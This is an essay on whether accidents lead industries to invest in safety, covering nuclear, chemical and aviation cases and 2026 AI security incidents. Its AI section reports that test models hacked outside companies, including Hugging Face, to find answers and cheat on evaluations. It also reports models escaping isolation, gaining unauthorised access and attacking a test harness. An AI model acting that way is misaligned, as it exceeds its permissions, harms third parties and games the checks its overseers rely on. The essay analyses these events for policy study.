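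Residents learned little from a new flood that they couldn't have found in public flood maps and decades of local records, so someone who used all of that history would barely change their estimate of the risk after one more flood. Gallagher concluded that people either forget earlier floods or never knew about them because they moved in later. Insurance take-up fell back faster in towns with growing populations, which supports the second explanation, but it did not jump more in counties with many newcomers.

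Flood insurance also rose in towns that stayed dry but got the same local TV news as a flooded town. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded town and lasted six years. It was just as large when the two towns had very different histories of flooding, so viewers apparently didn't consider whether the news was relevant to them. This is better evidence for the influence of news than Pachur found in people's estimates of causes of death.

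Some of the increase in flood insurance after a disaster comes from a legal requirement rather than fear. Households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, used records of individual policies on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts to separate the two causes. *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, Kousky's summary for the magazine *Resources*, reports that insurance rose by just over 7 percent in the year after a hurricane and that the effect was gone by the third year. Purchases that no aid rule required rose by only 1.5 percent.

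The requirement can't explain everything Gallagher found, because most households in towns that didn't flood wouldn't have received aid. But it seems to have increased insurance purchases more than worry did. Kousky suggests that governments could use the interest that follows a disaster to pass insurance requirements people would otherwise oppose, though making households keep their policies may be harder.

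### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The accident was a good example of a warning shot, a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but not so severe that nobody can respond.

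A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators caught the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants.

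The political scientist Joseph Rees tells the story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Before the accident, each company ran its plants as it liked and took little interest in the others. Afterwards, the companies realised that one careless company could ruin them all, because the public and the government would blame nuclear power in general for the next meltdown. Even a company with safe plants therefore had a strong reason to care about the safety of everyone else's.

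*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US government's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the institute worked three decades later. The institute inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review, then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

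Once a year, the institute's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, the institute congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

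Besides embarrassment, the companies faced pressure from their shared insurer, which could see the grades and charged less to insure plants with good ones. The insurer also required each company to belong to the institute or prove that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried to leave. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reinforced both pressures because it could close a plant.

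These pressures worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984, including staff who slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy the institute, which kept up its visits and complaints. The regulator then ordered the plant to shut. A panel of industry experts condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

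Each company paid for the institute in proportion to the number of reactors it owned. The institute's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. That covered only the inspectors, and the companies also had to pay for better training, new control rooms and whatever repairs the inspectors recommended. Most were regulated monopolies when the institute began, so a company that spent more on safety didn't risk losing its customers to a careless rival.

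The institute tracked emergency shutdowns, the performance of safety equipment and workers' exposure to radiation. Over 30 years, automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly, and *Changing Business as Usual* also reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the institute, because the federal regulator got stricter at the same time and the institute kept its grades secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

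Attention to nuclear safety also varied over time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a critical history, describes how regulation and enforcement increased after the accident and how Congress attacked both in the 1990s. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the first stuck valve, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found it.

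### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Several of the plant's safety systems were not working that night, though Union Carbide blamed the leak on sabotage.

The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between companies, so an accident at one could hurt the reputation of them all.

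Their answer was Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985 and which the main US trade association adopted in 1989. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Nash, who has studied such codes, points out that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

This program was designed much like the nuclear industry's response, but its enforcement was weaker. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

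The codes also didn't set targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and what kind. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the plants' toxic emissions reports, which Congress had made compulsory in 1986 in response to Bhopal. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

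Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than companies outside it, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined because membership made a dirty company look like a clean one. They are fairly confident that the programme didn't help, but less confident that it did harm, because the negative effect lost its statistical significance when they controlled for permanent differences between companies. The effect may also have appeared because members reported their emissions more honestly or had already made the easiest cuts.

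Emissions are an odd way to judge a programme that began with an accident, since a plant can release little waste and still have a serious accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at accidents directly, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Safer companies might have been more likely to join, so they used pressure from pollution regulators, which led some companies to join but shouldn't have affected their accidents. They found fewer accidents among members, so the programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution.

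From 2005, the association made members hire outside auditors. It is hard to find any benefit from this, though it should have helped if the problem was a lack of checking. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found none on emissions at 821 plants. An auditor who confirms that a company has a safety management system has much less power than a regulator who can close the plant.

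The association's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused the fall.

Responsible Care may have been more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the companies had a self-regulatory body. That was good for the companies, but it also gave them less reason to care about each other's safety, because they had less to fear from public blame for another company's accident.

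Member companies paid for their own compliance with the codes. Congress later made part of this spending compulsory. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that Responsible Care has much in common with a section of the Clean Air Act that requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe could happen and write a plan to prevent it.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

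Airlines have good reason to care about safety because frightened people don't fly. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991, airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights and had four or five accidents a year, so the risk per flight had fallen by a factor of between 30 and 60. In 2017, nobody anywhere in the world died in a commercial passenger jet crash.

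Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A Lion Air flight went down off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019.

The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single external sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a financial reason to play down anything new.

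The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had let Boeing employees do much of the checking for it. *Changing Business as Usual* had praised this kind of arrangement in 2011 as a good way for industry and government to share experts. The arrangement saves the government from matching Boeing's salaries. But from 2009 Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

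After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors and can't keep overriding the pilots, and the FAA made simulator training compulsory. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do safety checks on its behalf, and required manufacturers to tell the agency more about their flight control software.

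The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, most of which went to the consequences rather than prevention. In a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors in 2021, $1.77 billion went to airlines that had lost the use of their planes, $500 million to the families of the dead and the rest to a fine. Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern in government. In a 2025 agreement, Boeing promised to spend $455 million on safety, quality and compliance, about 2 percent of what the crashes had cost it, though it has presumably spent more on safety than the agreement required.

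In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts at the factory. Nobody died. The failure had nothing to do with MCAS, which suggests that Boeing had fixed the software but not the cause of its carelessness. This time the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month until October 2025. The cap gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to improve its factories, since it couldn't sell more planes until it satisfied the regulator.

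### What makes the spending last

The US Navy probably has the best record of learning from an accident. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. The last was the nuclear submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people on board after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that the Navy had a new safety system within 54 days, and that it has never lost a submarine certified under that system. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules.

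A comparison of the Navy with the three industries suggests four conditions that help an accident produce lasting investment.

| Case | Shared reputation | Identifiable cause | Enforcer | Continued attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Strong | Yes | Regulator, insurer and peers | Inspections every two years | Fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Chemicals after Bhopal | Strong, then weaker | Disputed | Weak within the programme | Yearly self-assessment | Fewer accidents, but no faster fall in emissions |
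| Boeing after the 737 MAX | Weak | Yes | Regulator | Uneven | Software fixed, factory failure in 2024 |
| US Navy after *Thresher* | Not needed, with one owner | Yes | Independent safety office | Certification for the submarine's whole life | No certified submarine lost |

Companies have a reason to pay for each other's safety when the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident. After the 737 MAX crashes, people blamed Boeing and kept flying. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, delivered 863 planes in 2019 to Boeing's 380. Airbus had little reason to help Boeing build safer planes, and the manufacturers didn't set up anything like the nuclear industry's institute.

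When an accident has a clear cause, people can more easily agree on which safety measures to fund, but they may fix only that cause. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress and the oil industry worked hard to make tankers safer and improve responses to tanker spills. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, they did too little to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling, which caused the next great spill.

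The enforcer probably matters most. In both the nuclear and chemical industries, companies in each industry shared a reputation and an industry body, but only the nuclear body had the backing of a regulator ready to close plants. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry. Kousky's finding about flood insurance is consistent with this.

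Continued attention is the hardest condition to meet, because successful prevention removes reminders of the danger. Fear of floods fades within a decade, even among people who have been through one. The nuclear institute schedules inspections and an uncomfortable meeting of chief executives whether or not anything has gone wrong lately, so attention to safety doesn't depend on fear.

These conditions are plausible, but four cases can't prove them. The nuclear and chemical industries differed in many other ways. King and Lenox note that far fewer companies ran nuclear plants and that regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI labs are also few, but they compete much harder.

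### Accidents that changed little

Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the MAX crashes are famous partly because so much changed afterwards, so they are a biased sample of accidents. If an industry has 50 serious failures and reforms after two of them, someone who studies only those two will conclude that accidents reliably lead to reform.

The oil company BP sought further budget cuts at one refinery even after serious accidents at another. In 2000, its Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially deadly accidents in two weeks. Government investigators found weaknesses in how BP managed safety, and the chief executive told staff that the company would learn from the accidents. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. American investigators found that BP had not made the changes across its refineries that were needed after Grangemouth.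 BP had set out to cut budgets at Texas City by 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. In 2006, a BP pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico.

BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. But it tracked and rewarded the prevention of common accidents, such as slips and sprains, and paid much less attention to the rare failures that can destroy a refinery. The falling injury rate probably made the company feel safer than it was.

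People cite Grangemouth mainly because investigators went back to it after Texas City. Without that worse accident, few people outside the industry would remember it, and no one would list it among accidents that failed to change a company.

The studies of voters and homeowners largely avoid this problem, because they didn't pick disasters for being famous. Healy and Malhotra used every natural disaster in a national database that records damage of $50,000 or more. Gallagher used hundreds of floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. These studies may understate the effect an industrial accident can have, since a flood has no careless company to blame and no rival firms with a reputation to protect. Still, in these broader samples, disasters raised insurance purchases for less than ten years and had no detectable effect on public spending to prepare for the next one.

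## What the AI security incidents of 2026 changed

AI has had no accident on the scale of Bhopal, but several incidents in the summer of 2026 served as warnings. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. In September, Google confirmed that its models had done the same, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

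The damage from the Hugging Face incident was small, and nobody had told the models to attack outsiders. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If warning shots shift investment toward safety, the actions of the labs and the US government over the following months should show some sign of it.

### How OpenAI missed the early signs

OpenAI tested the models on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many of the models kept trying, and some tried to cheat by looking for answers on other companies' computers.

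OpenAI already had tools that would probably have stopped the models that breached Hugging Face. It used one of them, a system that monitors models' written reasoning, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the same instructions and software as the public version of ChatGPT.

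In late May, one team noticed models getting onto the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the models' behaviour was. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

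A bigger safety research budget might therefore have made little difference. OpenAI needed to spend compute on running safeguards it had already built, and it needed someone with the information and authority to stop the tests.

### Whether experts foresaw the danger

An accident should change a budget most when it reveals something new. The Hugging Face incident revealed fairly little about what models could do, at least to people who followed research on AI hacking. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published a day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that expert assessments and benchmarks had already given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack if developers turned off their safeguards.

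The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested models on realistic simulations of a company's network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, could both consistently take over the whole network. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

Epoch AI treated the models' willingness to attack a real company, just to cheat on a test, as very important and separate from their ability to do it. That willingness also had a precedent, since the institute had recently described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and responded by trying to get into the system that ran the test.

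Epoch AI wrote its review in hindsight, which makes it easy to pick out the evidence that turned out to matter. It accepted that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and it cited no one who had publicly predicted that a lab's own test would end in a break-in at another company.

The incident may have changed how people felt about the danger more than what they knew about it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had presumably seen plenty of test results by then, but he called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His reaction fits the research on how people judge rare events from experience.

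### From the pacing letter to the White House accord

Not everyone reacted as Altman did. The week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Industry leaders also disagreed about what to do. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists four competing statements from five days in late July. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued for AI models that anyone can download, because they give defenders more tools. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone access to superintelligence, so that a few companies and governments couldn't control it.

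The fourth was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28 and signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wanted the option of a pause, but as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

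*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped some internal jobs that could run code or reach the internet. On August 7, the company paused internal work on Astra, its next major model. On August 18, it announced a wider slowdown, which included pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success) on models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

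Anthropic had taken the opposite position four days earlier, when it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that both companies were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping."

By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. It had so many users that, to save compute, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman had also told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

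OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, it also delayed the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version had become more persistent at completing tasks, a trait that had contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

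OpenAI also wrote new review rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules then in force. The company now reviews a model before its own staff can use it and again before release. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

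Politicians mostly asked the labs to act voluntarily. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing. The federal framework for reviewing frontier models was voluntary and secret. A group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

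On September 29, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of safety checks in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems they shouldn't.
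2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the company's safety teams and auditors.

The first layer covers almost exactly what had gone wrong over the summer. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord also sets no limit on how fast the labs can go, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race.

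### Proposals for new laws and capability limits

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, setting out the plan that began with outside evaluators at Anthropic. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier lab, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

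On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic, another leading lab, also supported limits, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

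By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards for labs. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closest to forcing companies to pay for prevention. It would make them liable for harm their models' unintended actions cause to third parties, put government evaluators inside the labs and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

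| Kind of response | Main examples | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | The pacing letter, Amodei's essays, OpenAI's proposed limits | Published, but they oblige nobody to act |
| Procedures | OpenAI's monitoring and review rules, the White House accord | OpenAI's rules in use, the accord voluntary |
| Binding rules | Three proposals in Congress, one of them without binding safety standards | None passed |
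| Money or compute | OpenAI's pauses, extra monitoring and redirected staff | Real, but without published amounts |

### How much money moved

No frontier lab appears to have published the size of any change in its safety staff, compute or budget since the incidents. OpenAI came closest when it said it was putting "significantly more compute resources" into monitoring and had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but it didn't say how much compute or how many people. Maundrill reports that OpenAI was also increasing its investment in alignment, again without a figure.

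"Significantly more" could refer to very different amounts. Doubling monitoring's share of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget would cost an extra $50 million a year if the share started at 0.1 percent, or $1 billion if it started at 2 percent.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, so its monitoring costs will grow as it does more of this work, even if nobody approves a larger safety budget. This may be the most important financial effect of the incident, although OpenAI could change the rule.

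The pauses also cost OpenAI money and delayed its research. Eleven days of the company's entire compute would cost about $1.5 billion at its 2026 rate, so the compute affected by the second pause must have cost less. OpenAI could have used some of the idle chips for other work, including serving customers, since it had been short of compute earlier that month. The delay probably hurt the company more than the idle chips did. OpenAI said in August that its response had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research."

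OpenAI moved people onto safety work but also lost several safety leaders, including Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. That would be 0.2 percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year. OpenAI did not mention the request when it set out its response in August.

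Most of the published amounts are for political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. One new pro-safety fund announced $4 million in spending, another reported $1.65 million in new donations, and a third, backed by Anthropic, gave $3 million to help a single candidate.

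Hashim thinks the incidents and the backlash to them hurt Leading the Future, but also blames its partisan moves and its failure to anticipate how angry OpenAI's staff would be. None of this political money is safety investment, since it doesn't pay for making models safer, but it could affect safety budgets if it helps elect politicians who pass binding rules.

### What happened to capability spending

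Capability spending shows no sign of falling. Basu reports that, on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed building more data centres.

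Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was set to reach up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company plans reported that October in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The four had spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. To keep up with that growth, AI safety spending would have had to rise by about 80 percent in a year.

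These totals can't show how the companies reacted to the incidents. They cover the whole year, include spending on things other than frontier AI, and reflect many decisions made before July. A company that has half-built a data centre won't abandon it because of a security incident, even if the incident frightens its leaders. A change in priorities would show up sooner in how a lab divides the compute it already has, but the labs don't publish that split.

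### Whether the industry's priorities changed

The best evidence for a real shift is that OpenAI paused its largest training run and delayed a finished model while its main rival carried on. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs.

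OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the theory that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, though the company had strong selfish reasons to pause. Its models had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so part of the danger fell on OpenAI itself and was not a hazard externality. If Freedman is right, OpenAI also risked losing researchers by continuing.

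There is broader evidence that priorities stayed much the same. OpenAI's pauses were partial, and Astra was on the market five weeks after the company paused internal work on it. Anthropic also had incidents but did not pause. The companies adopted new procedures quickly, but the only industry-wide agreement has no penalties.

OpenAI's plan to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, could support either view. The old framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the "critical" risk level until it had better controls. OpenAI announced the rewrite just after it found it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. The old rules dated mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical, so there were good reasons to update them. But a company that wanted to escape an expensive commitment would also rewrite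 them at that point.

The incidents probably changed OpenAI's priorities somewhat, while across the industry they changed language and procedures more than priorities. Several conditions helped earlier industries keep spending on safety after an accident, and the one AI most clearly lacks is someone to enforce safety requirements. That could change if Congress passes one of the stronger bills.

### Why it is too early to tell

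Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. The nuclear industry took about nine months after Three Mile Island to found its safety institute. Flood insurance take-up peaks in the year after a flood and then declines for years. If AI safety spending follows either pattern, early December would be too soon to see a lasting institution or a loss of interest.

It is also hard to separate the incidents from everything else that happened in 2026. Axios points out that pressure for government intervention had been building for months:

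- On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.
- On June 2, Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary review framework.
- On June 4, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause. It said Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without much human oversight.

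All of this, along with some of the government's toughest action, came before the Hugging Face disclosure. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials became concerned about its capabilities.

OpenAI's own explanation has the same problem. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the incident and, "separately", because of what Astra could do. More capable models made the incidents possible and would have frightened people even if no test had gone wrong. Without the incidents, OpenAI might have written many of the same rules a few months later.

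Researchers would normally compare labs that had incidents with similar labs that didn't, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had them. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little. Both had incidents and only OpenAI paused, so an incident doesn't automatically lead to a pause. But OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them, whereas Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, so OpenAI may have paused because it had more to fix.

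Better data would help more than waiting. If each lab published the share of its research compute that went to safety for each quarter since the start of 2025, outsiders could see whether that share rose after July 2026, whether it was already rising after the Mythos announcement in April, and whether it fell again once people stopped talking about Hugging Face.

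## How much safety spending a given level of risk would justify

Even if the labs published their safety budgets, we would need an estimate of the right amount to judge whether they were too small. To estimate what a society should pay to avoid a danger, economists typically multiply the expected number of deaths a measure would prevent by the value of a statistical life. Governments use this figure to value preventing one expected death, and in the United States it is about $10 million.

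US agencies get this figure mainly from wages, because workers demand extra pay for riskier jobs. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

### From a 1 percent risk to 5 percent of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to the risk that AI kills everyone. In earlier work, he asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Here he assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

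Suppose AI gives each person a 1 percent chance of death. Avoiding that is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects all the years someone has left, so it makes sense to spread the cost. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP.

The calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, people should pay at most half as much, and if it removed none, they should pay nothing, however frightened they were.

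Jones uses Covid-19 to show that people will make sacrifices on this scale. The United States reduced economic activity by about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

Jones admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. People who stayed home during the pandemic protected themselves first, while someone who pays for AI safety protects everyone equally.

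### How Jones's model sets the budget

Jones's model drops the assumption that money removes the whole risk. A typical person has a fixed income, chooses how much to spend on AI safety, and consumes the rest. In the main scenario, the spending lasts ten years, after which either AI kills everyone or the danger passes for good. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

The best budget is the one at which another dollar for safety costs as much in lost enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. In symbols,

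*u*′(*c*) = −*p*′(*x*) × *V*

where *c* is consumption, *x* is safety spending, *p*(*x*) is the chance of extinction at that level of spending, and *V* is the present value of the life that would follow. The left side is the enjoyment a person gives up with the last dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by what survival is worth.

Jones rearranges this into a formula for *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

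*s*/(1 − *s*) = *e* × *p* × *v*

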